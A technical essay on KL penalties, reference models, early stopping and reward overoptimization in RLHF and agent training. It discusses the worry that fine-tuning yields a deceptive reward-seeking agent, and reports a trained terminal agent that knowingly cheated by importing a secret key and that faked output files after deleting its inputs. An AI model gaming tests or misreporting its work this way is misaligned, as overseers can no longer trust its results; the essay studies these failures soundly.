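The Bayesian reading matters for safety because it bears on whether a fine-tuned language model is still a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a pretrained model predicts what text the world would produce. A prompt conditions that prediction on an observation. If the prompt begins like a careful research paper, for example, the model predicts the text most likely to follow such an opening. Fine-tuning might also condition the prediction, but on a less direct observation, such as "this text satisfies the raters". The RLHF conditioning hypothesis holds that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor and that fine-tuning has only set what it conditions on.

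Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model may instead be an agent that pursues high reward, or some other goal, and may deceive its developers in the process. Developers could make a predictor safer by choosing a safe condition and a reward that selects it, but they would have no reason to expect a change of condition to stop an agent from pursuing its goal.

Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain", and describe two ways it could fail. A model that predicts people must already contain machinery for planning, and fine-tuning might use that machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the predictor. This could happen if the outcome depends heavily on the path that training takes. If training instead tends toward the simplest solution wherever it starts, it might favor a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward, because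 storing a complicated condition in the weights could take more space. They consider the hypothesis more likely in the path-dependent case, because training then starts from a model that they think is a predictor. A KL penalty or some continued pretraining would help keep it a predictor.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the condition is still uncertain. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

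The result from Korbak and colleagues supports the hypothesis less than it might appear to. The result is about the probabilities of responses, while the hypothesis is about how the network produces them and what it will do on new prompts. A predictor and an agent could give identical probabilities on every training prompt, so developers could not tell which they had from the fact that the model reached π* on those prompts.

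### Whether the reward is evidence

The Bayesian reading is literal in some cases. Suppose r is the logarithm of the probability that a rater approves a response as inoffensive. At β = 1, the likelihood is that probability, and π* is the reference model conditioned on the rater's approval. At β = 0.5, the likelihood is the probability squared, as if two independent raters had approved, and at β = 0.1 it is as if ten had. If one answer has a 90% chance of approval and another has 60%, one approval multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 1.5, and ten multiply them by about 58. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards this way where possible, and otherwise at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update.

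Ordinary reward models don't work like this. A Bradley-Terry score describes how a response would compare with others, and exp(r) isn't the probability of anything a rater observed. The acceptance test supplies an event, but one can define such a test for any reward that has a maximum, even a poor reward, so the test doesn't show that the reward represents evidence. The comparisons don't determine β either.

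If developers collected ten times as many comparisons with the same proportions of wins and losses, the best-fitting rewards would stay the same, and so would π*, the posterior over responses. But someone who used Bayes' rule to infer which response people like best would become more certain.

Fan more cautiously calls π* a generalized Bayes update and exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood", which allows a score to replace the probability of real evidence. All the algebra still holds under that description, but it no longer follows that the fine-tuned model predicts what text would appear if some observation were true.

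Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also say it doesn't yet explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022), average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. When the tilt is weak, the tilted distributions do follow such a curve as β decreases. But each of those distributions is the optimum of a different objective, while the measurements came from successive stages of a training run, which the Bayesian reading doesn't describe.

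### What a stopped run approximates

The policy is the posterior only at the optimum. Hubinger and colleagues write that penalized training approaches variational inference "as it converges", and Fan says he doesn't claim that practical algorithms reach π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimizer of the penalized objective and lists other factors that affect the outcome, including sampling and the assignment of credit to individual steps. Describing a trained model as the reference model updated on evidence therefore implies that training converged to the tilted distribution.

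Any stopped run that scores higher than the reference model on the penalized objective is also closer to the posterior, as measured by KL(π ‖ π*). The policy that never answers D scores 0.73 at β = 1 with the original rewards, compared with 0.52 for the reference model and 0.97 for π*, so it has closed about half of the gap between them.

Because D has the highest reward, even a weaker tilt would raise its probability by a larger factor than any other response's. Such a policy has eliminated D, so it is not a partial update equivalent to the posterior for weaker evidence.

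Whether a run passes through weaker posteriors on its way depends on how it learns. In one idealized process, the log-probability of each response changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's average reward. Without a penalty, the policy at time t is then exactly the tilted distribution with β = 1/t, so stopping early is the same as using weaker evidence. Ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently even in a simple model with one adjustable score (a logit) per response. The rate for each score is also multiplied by the response's current probability:

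| Response | Current probability | Reward minus average | Initial rate of change of its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.52 | −0.312 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.144 |
| C | 0.09 | 1.48 | 0.133 |
| D | 0.01 | 3.48 | 0.035 |

The KL penalty doesn't change these initial rates, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference model. B's logit rises about four times as fast as D's, although any tilted distribution would favor D. If training stops soon after the start, the policy has therefore moved toward higher reward but isn't the posterior for any β. In a real network the responses share parameters, so neither rule exactly describes how the policy changes.

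*Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) treats early stopping itself as approximate Bayesian inference, but over a network's weights. Training for the same number of steps from every possible random start would produce a distribution over weights, and one run is a single sample from it. More steps fit the data better but shrink the distribution. The evidence lower bound increases with both fit and spread, so the best stopping time is where the bound peaks. On a small network that predicted house prices, it peaked at about the same step as performance on test data.

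That posterior is over weights given data, whereas π* is over responses given a reward. The argument also requires a broad initial distribution, but preference fine-tuning usually starts from one fixed set of weights. Maclaurin and colleagues write that gradient descent "doesn't even try to produce a good approximate posterior" and claim only that stopping early is better than collapsing to a point.

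The problem remains with a variational objective. *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks*, a 2020 paper, trained networks to learn a mean and a variance for each weight. In the standard setup, the lower bound was still rising after 100 passes through the data. If the variances start small and training stops early, they stay small. The distribution is then close to a single best-fitting set of weights, and its spread reflects the initial variances more than the evidence.

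Hubinger and colleagues don't believe that the formal result extends to early stopping, but they suspect that the difference may matter little in practice. They cite Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping. That finding concerns how much true reward a policy earns at a given divergence, and two policies with the same reward and divergence can still distribute probability differently. Hubinger and colleagues also describe mode collapse, in which a fine-tuned model favors one high-reward way of responding and neglects others that may be equally good. A policy that has dropped one of several equally rewarded responses has not reached the posterior, which keeps them in their original proportions.

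## Setting the strength of the penalty

The penalized objective has one free parameter, β, but developers also have to choose a reference model and decide whether to keep β fixed, how to estimate the divergence from samples, and where to apply the penalty in the training code. Some of these choices change the target distribution as much as changing β would.

The strength of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing the reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's own responses, so each nat of divergence lowers the objective by β standard deviations of reward. They used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Both penalties allow large changes in probability. In the tilted distribution at β = 0.1, a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies a response's relative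 probability by exp(10), or about 22,000. At 0.03 the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

### Choosing the reference model

Lambert writes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The choice can change what the policy learns to do. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers from plain GPT-2 and from a GPT-2 that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, using the starting model as the reference in each case. The policy that started from plain GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the policy that started from the supervised model. The supervised start also led to less accurate summaries. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each policy on each dataset and found that 11 on Reddit and 20 on news were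 accurate, compared with 26 and 29 for the policy that mostly copied. The experiment changed the starting point and the reference together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

Sampling temperature also changes the reference distribution. Ziegler and colleagues divided the model's logits by 0.5 or 0.7 before training, which shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones. An unusual response then needs a larger reward advantage to overcome its lower starting probability.

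Developers can also reset the reference during training by replacing it with the current policy. If each stage reaches its optimum, the second stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again:

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r/β) · exp(r/β) = π₀(y|x) exp(2r/β)

One reset therefore has the same effect as halving β, and n stages have the same effect as dividing β by n. For the four responses at β = 1, the first stage raises the probability of D from 1% to 20.8%, and the second raises it to 79.4%. After the second stage, the policy is 0.84 nats from its new reference but 3.37 nats from the original model. With enough resets the policy approaches the reward maximum, so a penalty with a moving reference slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it eventually moves.

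Another way to limit how far a policy drifts is to reward it for assigning high probability to a particular body of text. Lambert describes how OpenAI added a term to InstructGPT's objective that does this with pretraining documents, because preference training had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks. Some versions of DPO add a similar term for the chosen responses. The standard DPO loss depends only on how likely the chosen response becomes relative to the rejected one, so it can improve while both become less likely.

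### A fixed coefficient or a controller

With a fixed β, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For a given reward and reference model, the tilted distribution has only one divergence, so runs that differ only in their seeds can't all have reached it. To make runs comparable, they adjusted β during training to steer the policy toward a target divergence:

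e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_next = β · (1 + K_β · e), with K_β = 0.1

Suppose that the target is 10 nats and β starts at 0.1:

| Update | Measured KL | Error | Error after clipping | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1030 |
| 3 | 7 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1010 |

The penalty coefficient β increases when the divergence is too high and decreases when it is too low. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so a noisy measurement can't disrupt training, but doubling β takes about 35 updates.

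A controller that adjusts β can react too slowly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run with an adaptive β that started at 0.05 began to lose reward partway through training. The policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but its policy diverged much further from the original model. Both rewards came from the reward model used in training, so they don't show which policy people would have preferred.

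If the divergence settles at the target and the policy is optimal for the final β, the policy is the tilted distribution for that KL budget. But a controller can hold the divergence at 10 nats even when another policy with the same divergence would earn more reward. The target can also be too high for any reward-maximizing policy to reach. For the four responses, such a policy is at most 4.61 nats from the reference, so with a target of 5 nats, β would keep shrinking toward zero.

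Some developers added a limit on KL outside the objective. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes training with an adaptive β that started between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because in their experience larger values were associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Controllers have since become less common. According to Lambert, developers went back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty, and the widely used training library TRL removed its adaptive controller in a rewrite. The open-instruct library uses a fixed β of 0.05.

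### Estimating the divergence

Training code has to estimate the divergence from sampled responses. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared ways to do this that developers now call k1, k2 and k3. If δ = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] for a response sampled from the policy, they are

k1 = δ  k2 = δ²/2  k3 = exp(−δ) − 1 + δ

The first, k1, is the log-ratio δ, which has the right average but varies widely between responses. Squaring makes k2 nonnegative and less noisy but adds some bias. k3 adds exp(−δ) − 1 to δ. This term averages exactly zero because the average of π₀/π over the policy's responses is 1, so adding it leaves the average unchanged. It also tends to cancel the noise in δ because it falls when δ rises.

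The short and long answers from the first example show how well this works. The reference model gives each 50%, and the table compares a policy that has moved slightly, to 60% long answers, with one that has moved to 90%:

| | True value | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% long: average | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 60% long: standard deviation | | 0.199 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 90% long: average | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
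| 90% long: standard deviation | | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 90% long: average gradient when placed in the loss | 0.198 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.400 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, the standard deviation of k1 is ten times the KL divergence it estimates, and k3 removes nearly all of that noise. At 90%, k3 is slightly noisier than k1, and k2 underestimates the divergence by 23%.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes reducing the noise by Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. This suits language models because they output a probability for every possible next token. The estimator can therefore sum over the whole vocabulary at each position, so only the preceding text is sampled.

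All three estimators require responses sampled from the policy being scored. According to PyTorch's documentation, k3 computed on tokens from any other source is still a nonnegative measure of difference but no longer estimates either KL divergence. This often matters because many systems keep training on responses from a slightly older policy.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A KL estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction, depending on whether the code subtracts the penalty from the reward or adds it to the loss.

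In the first arrangement, which Ziegler and colleagues used, each response's score becomes r − β·k1. The algorithm treats this score as fixed and makes the response more or less likely accordingly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the resulting gradient is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the gradient of the true penalized objective.

In the second arrangement, the code differentiates the estimator itself. With k1, the penalty then adds noise to training but doesn't, on average, pull the policy toward the reference. The reference model's log-probability doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so only the gradient of log π(y|x) remains, and this gradient averages to zero over the policy's own responses because their probabilities sum to 1.

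The last row of the table shows the size of the error for a policy with a single adjustable logit. Using k2 in the loss gives the correct average gradient, although k2's value is biased. Using k3 gives an average gradient twice as large as it should be. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, and notes that the gradient of k2 also becomes biased when the samples come from an older policy.

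The error in k3 is systematic. Its average gradient is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), which only weakly penalizes the policy for adding strange responses. Suppose the policy produces a strange string half the time and the reference model would produce it once in 100,000 tries. The gradient of k2 pushes against that string with a weight of log 50,000, or about 10.8, while the weight for k3 is always below 1.

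The optimum changes too. If λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, maximizing reward minus β · KL(π₀ ‖ π) gives

π(y|x) = β π₀(y|x) / [λ − r(x, y)]

For the four responses at β = 1, λ is about 4.014:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 22.8% | 31.0% | 25.3% | 20.8% |
| Optimum with k3 in the loss | 14.9% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 70.6% |

Implementations usually apply k3 to each token, so their exact optimum will differ from this one. But a theorem about the tilted distribution doesn't apply to a run just because its configuration file lists a KL coefficient.

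### From small penalties to none

The largest recent change is in the training of models that reason at length or use tools. An openly documented example is TMax (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Training with TMax raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 21% to 33%. The reward came from automatic tests of whether the agent had completed each task.

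| Year | Recipe | Reward or task | Reference model | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, style | Human choices | GPT-2 fine-tuned on books | Adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | Human choices | GPT-2 | 0.1 |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Human choices | GPT-2 | 0.03 |
| 2023 | PPO in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* | Reward model | Initial model | Adjusted, starting at 0.05 |
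| 2024 | *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* | Style classifiers | Original language model | Adjusted, starting at 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2026 | TMax | Automatic tests | None | 0 |
| 2026 | GLM-5, as described by Lambert | Tool-using agents | None | No penalty |
| 2026 | Kimi K3, as described by Lambert | Tool-using agents | None | No penalty |

The values of β are not directly comparable because the rewards differ in scale and the responses differ in length. The runs also differ in length. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses. A standard TMax run has 128,000 attempts (500 steps of 256), but each can involve up to 64 tool calls.

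Developers give several reasons for dropping the penalty. Lambert quotes GLM-5's developers, who removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and says that developers of earlier reasoning models often dropped it to help the model learn more. A policy that has to discover long chains of reasoning may need to write text that its starting model would almost never produce, and the penalty lowers the reward for such text. Dropping it also saves the computation of scoring each response with a second model.

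Ivison and colleagues found that the reward often fell sharply after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made these collapses less severe but also lowered the reward overall, so they set β to zero. They kept the checkpoint that did best on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark, which let them use a run even if it later collapsed.

They mention this trade-off in a single sentence and don't give the coefficient. The lower reward comes from the first version of their work, which used 14,600 tasks. They later used a language model to review those tasks, and it flagged 76% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. The unpenalized policy may have earned more reward because it learned faster, or partly because it was freer to exploit weak tests.

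### Limits on drift from the sampler

Agent recipes without a reference penalty still restrict the policy, but they compare it with the model that generated the training samples, which is usually a few updates old. In TMax, the software that generates text and the software that trains the network also compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Lambert argues that this mismatch causes failures sooner than drift from the starting model does over trajectories of 20 or more turns. Ivison and colleagues found that instability grew after 10 turns and saw none in pilot runs with fewer than 5.

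PPO's limit on step size is an early version of this restriction. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and let A be the token's advantage, which measures how much better than expected the response scored. PPO maximizes the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good response by more than 20% brings no further gain, and neither does lowering the probability of a token in a bad response by more than 20%.

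The ratio is a poor guide for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3, but the distribution has barely changed. If a common token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within PPO's limits even though 15% of the total probability has moved to other tokens. TMax uses a method called DPPO, which instead leaves a token out of the update if its probability has changed by more than 0.1. DPPO would keep the rare token and leave out the common one. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have their own rules for leaving out tokens that have drifted too far. Ivison and colleagues also computed the network's final layer at higher numerical precision and sampled 32 attempts per task instead of 8, and both changes made training more stable.

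Without the reference penalty, the optimum is still the reward maximum, even if these limits keep each step small. Small steps can add up because the sampler changes along with the policy. A token whose probability starts at 1 in 100,000 and grows by 20% in each round of sampling reaches one half after 60 rounds.

### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

Another reason for the change, according to Lambert, is that automatically verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models". Unlike a reward model, a program that checks the answer to an arithmetic problem works equally well however unusual the reasoning, so there is less need for a penalty that keeps the policy close to familiar text. This also explains why, as Lambert reports, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty while many agent recipes don't.

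The argument depends on how closely the check matches what developers want, and TMax provides evidence that it can match poorly. A language model reviewed the original 14,601 tasks and found only 7.7% free of problems. In 10.9% of the tasks, the agent's starting files already contained the answer. Ivison and colleagues, including Lambert, had a model repair the flawed tasks and dropped the 1,036 it didn't fix.

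The trained agent still sometimes tried to cheat. On a codebreaking task, it imported the secret key from the program it was supposed to attack, described this in its reasoning as cheating, and submitted the solution anyway. On another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, so the tests worked in these cases. Ivison and colleagues found them in what they call a light check, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

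This evidence doesn't show that the missing penalty caused the cheating, which would require comparing otherwise identical agents trained with and without the penalty. The starting model might have cheated too. The evidence supports a weaker version of Lambert's claim. A sound test stays accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model, but a policy can learn to exploit a flawed test as it can any other proxy.

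### What keeps an unpenalized policy close

Without the penalty, a policy may still not move as far as it can. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes while the reward kept climbing. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that this happens because many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find one close to where it started.

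One study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and used unrelated benchmarks to measure how much each had forgotten. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning retained far more of their earlier abilities.

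Training large models to convergence takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a three-layer network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL(π ‖ π₀), the direction used in the penalty, explained 93%, and the size of the change in the network's weights explained 34%. Lambert's textbook quotes the 96% figure, but R² was 0.71 for the language models.

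Two further experiments helped identify the cause. On the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on the correct labels that required the smallest divergence from the starting model. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that staying close to the starting model protects earlier abilities, whatever the training method. On the chemistry task, they compared four methods that differed in whether they used the model's own samples and whether they learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own samples kept it closer to the starting model, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

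They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). Suppose B and D are correct and A and C are wrong. The closest successful policy is then the 96.8% to 3.2% split between B and D described earlier, which has a divergence of 1.17 nats. Always answering D is equally successful but has a divergence of 4.61 nats.

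The proof models training as repeatedly keeping the successful samples and fitting the policy to them. Under ordinary gradient ascent with one logit per response, B's initial advantage over D keeps growing, and D's probability approaches zero. The final divergence is 1.20 nats, only 0.03 above the minimum, so a policy can stay very close to the reference model by this measure and still stop producing a correct answer.

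The theorem also relies on many responses sharing the highest reward. A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so usually only one response has the highest reward. If the reward model has overrated a worthless response and ranked it highest, even the closest policy that maximizes reward will produce that response.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, not with penalized reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that the penalty is redundant. In the 2023 PPO experiment, removing KL control led to a much higher divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't study methods that learn from samples of an older policy, as TMax does, and they say it is unknown whether their findings hold for the largest models.

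## Deciding when to stop training

Stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment can produce exactly the same policy as training with a KL penalty, but only if the run follows a particular path.

### When stopping equals a penalty

In discrete steps, the idealized process described earlier multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1:

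π_next(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(η r(x, y))

The multipliers compound, so after k steps the policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(kη r(x, y))

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(kη), so doubling the length of the run has the same effect as halving β. For the four responses A to D, with η = 0.01, training reaches the optimum for β = 1 at step 100, for β = 0.5 at step 200, and for β = 0.25 at step 400.

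Adding a KL penalty to this process changes the policy's speed but not its path. Each step now multiplies the probabilities by exp{η[r − β log(π/π₀)]}, and the policy after k steps is the tilted distribution for a coefficient of

β / [1 − (1 − ηβ)^k]

With β = 1 and η = 0.01, this coefficient is 1.58 after 100 steps and 1.02 after 400. The penalized run slows down and settles at the optimum for β = 1, while the unpenalized run reaches that policy at step 100 and moves past it.

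Ordinary gradient ascent with one logit per response takes the different path described earlier, on which D's logit at first rises more slowly than those of B and C. The table compares the tilted distribution for β = 1 with an unpenalized run that follows the exact gradient and stops at the same average reward:

| | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
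| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 22.8% | 31.0% | 25.3% | 20.8% | 1.65 | 0.68 |
| Gradient ascent, stopped | 7.5% | 22.8% | 68.2% | 1.5% | 1.65 | 1.17 |

The gradient run gains reward mostly by favoring C, and the probability of D never exceeds 1.7% up to this point. No value of β would produce this policy.

### How true reward rises and falls

The best time to stop depends on when true reward peaks, which depends on the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment. Their gold model, which stood in for people, was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

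They then optimized policies, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against these proxies using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the starting model of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, they fitted these curves:

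Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL · log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and the fitted β describes how quickly overoptimization reduces it. This β is not the penalty coefficient, which was zero in these runs.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the full curves, so it has not passed such a test. They also doubt that it holds near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

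The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

α_RL − β_RL · log d − β_RL = 0

d_peak = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1)

The gain at the peak is β_RL · d_peak. To take made-up coefficients, α_RL = 1 and β_RL = 0.4 put the peak at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α_bon/(2β_bon) and the gain there is α_bon²/(4β_bon). (One of the paper's plots labels the first of these expressions as the maximum score, but it gives the location of the peak.)

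The location of the peak is sensitive to the coefficients, but the score near the peak is not. If β_RL were 0.44 instead of 0.40, the peak would move from 20 nats to 13, yet a run that stopped at 20 would still keep 97% of the possible gain. The formulas imply the same trade-off whatever the coefficients are:

| KL at stopping, relative to KL at the peak | Share of maximum gain, reinforcement learning | Share of maximum gain, best-of-n |
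|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | Below 0% |

Stopping too early by a given factor therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. In unpenalized PPO runs, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. If that pattern holds throughout, training for twice the optimal number of steps quadruples the divergence and loses about 39% of the gain.

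Larger reward models had a smaller β_RL and nearly the same α_RL, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score, but training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same divergence. Developers would therefore need a new stopping point for a new reward model but might be able to reuse one for a policy of a different size, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

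These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently, so even the best stopping point is a compromise between them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

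Random error in the reward model doesn't by itself explain the peak. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward would then bring half a point of gold reward on average, and gold reward would never start to fall. The decline requires either a different kind of noise, such as heavy-tailed errors, or a proxy that becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think the second cause was mainly responsible, because training moves the policy toward responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

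### Whether a penalty adds anything to stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with and without the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, so they describe its effect on that score as "akin to early stopping".

At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but the gold model rated both about equally. The penalized runs therefore had a wider gap between proxy and gold scores, and the two kinds of run produced different policies.

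That result rules out the idealized multiplicative process, in which both kinds of run pass through identical policies, and is more consistent with gradient ascent. In the four-response example, the gradient run stopped at 1.17 nats has a reward of 1.65, while the tilted distribution with the same divergence has a reward of 2.09. A penalized run takes many more steps to reach a given divergence, and those steps can lead to responses with higher proxy scores without moving the policy further from the reference model. If the proxy overrates those responses, the extra proxy reward brings no extra gold reward.

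This explanation is a conjecture. Gao and colleagues say they don't know why PPO's built-in limit on step size seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

If the conjecture is right, a KL penalty and early stopping are equivalent only when the proxy is fairly poor. With a proxy almost identical to the gold model, a higher proxy score at the same divergence would also mean a higher gold score, so the penalty would be better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues report the comparison for only one size of proxy. They mostly used default PPO settings and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Developers who replace a penalty with early stopping because of this experiment are assuming that its result holds for their own reward model and settings.

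### Stopping without a reward model

Direct methods such as DPO have no separate proxy score to watch, but their output quality has a similar peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, used seven values of β for each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

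Win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. In runs with a small β, which allows a larger KL budget, win rates often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Further training increased the divergence and made the summaries worse. The smallest model reached much higher divergences and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

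The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n. Reward falls at different rates after the peak under the two formulas, so the data don't show how much stopping late lowers it.

Ordinary training statistics were little help in finding the peak. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting preferences had much connection with its win rate. The probability of the preferred summaries fell while the win rate was still improving and kept falling after the win rate had started to drop, so it isn't a simple signal either.

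### How data limit the useful budget

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but didn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model, in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt, and developers have M comparisons collected in advance. With a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

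σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate limits. A policy with a divergence of K from a reference that ignores rewards can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about others. The best of m independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log m) on average, which gives the second term.

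Once the KL budget K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), increasing it further no longer raises the bound. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget in proportion to log(pM). If p is 0.01, the bound stops rising at 6.4 nats with 30,000 comparisons and at 8.7 nats with 300,000, and each further tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 nats.

Developers cannot simply use these figures as stopping points. They have no direct way to measure p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The proof also leaves a gap between two limits. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at 13.3 nats, while the policy that Aouad and colleagues construct to show the bound is nearly achievable has a limit of 6.7 nats.

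In that construction, the proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so maximizing it never lowers the expected true reward. A larger budget therefore brings no benefit but does no harm. Whether it does harm in practice depends on reward model errors that the proof does not cover.

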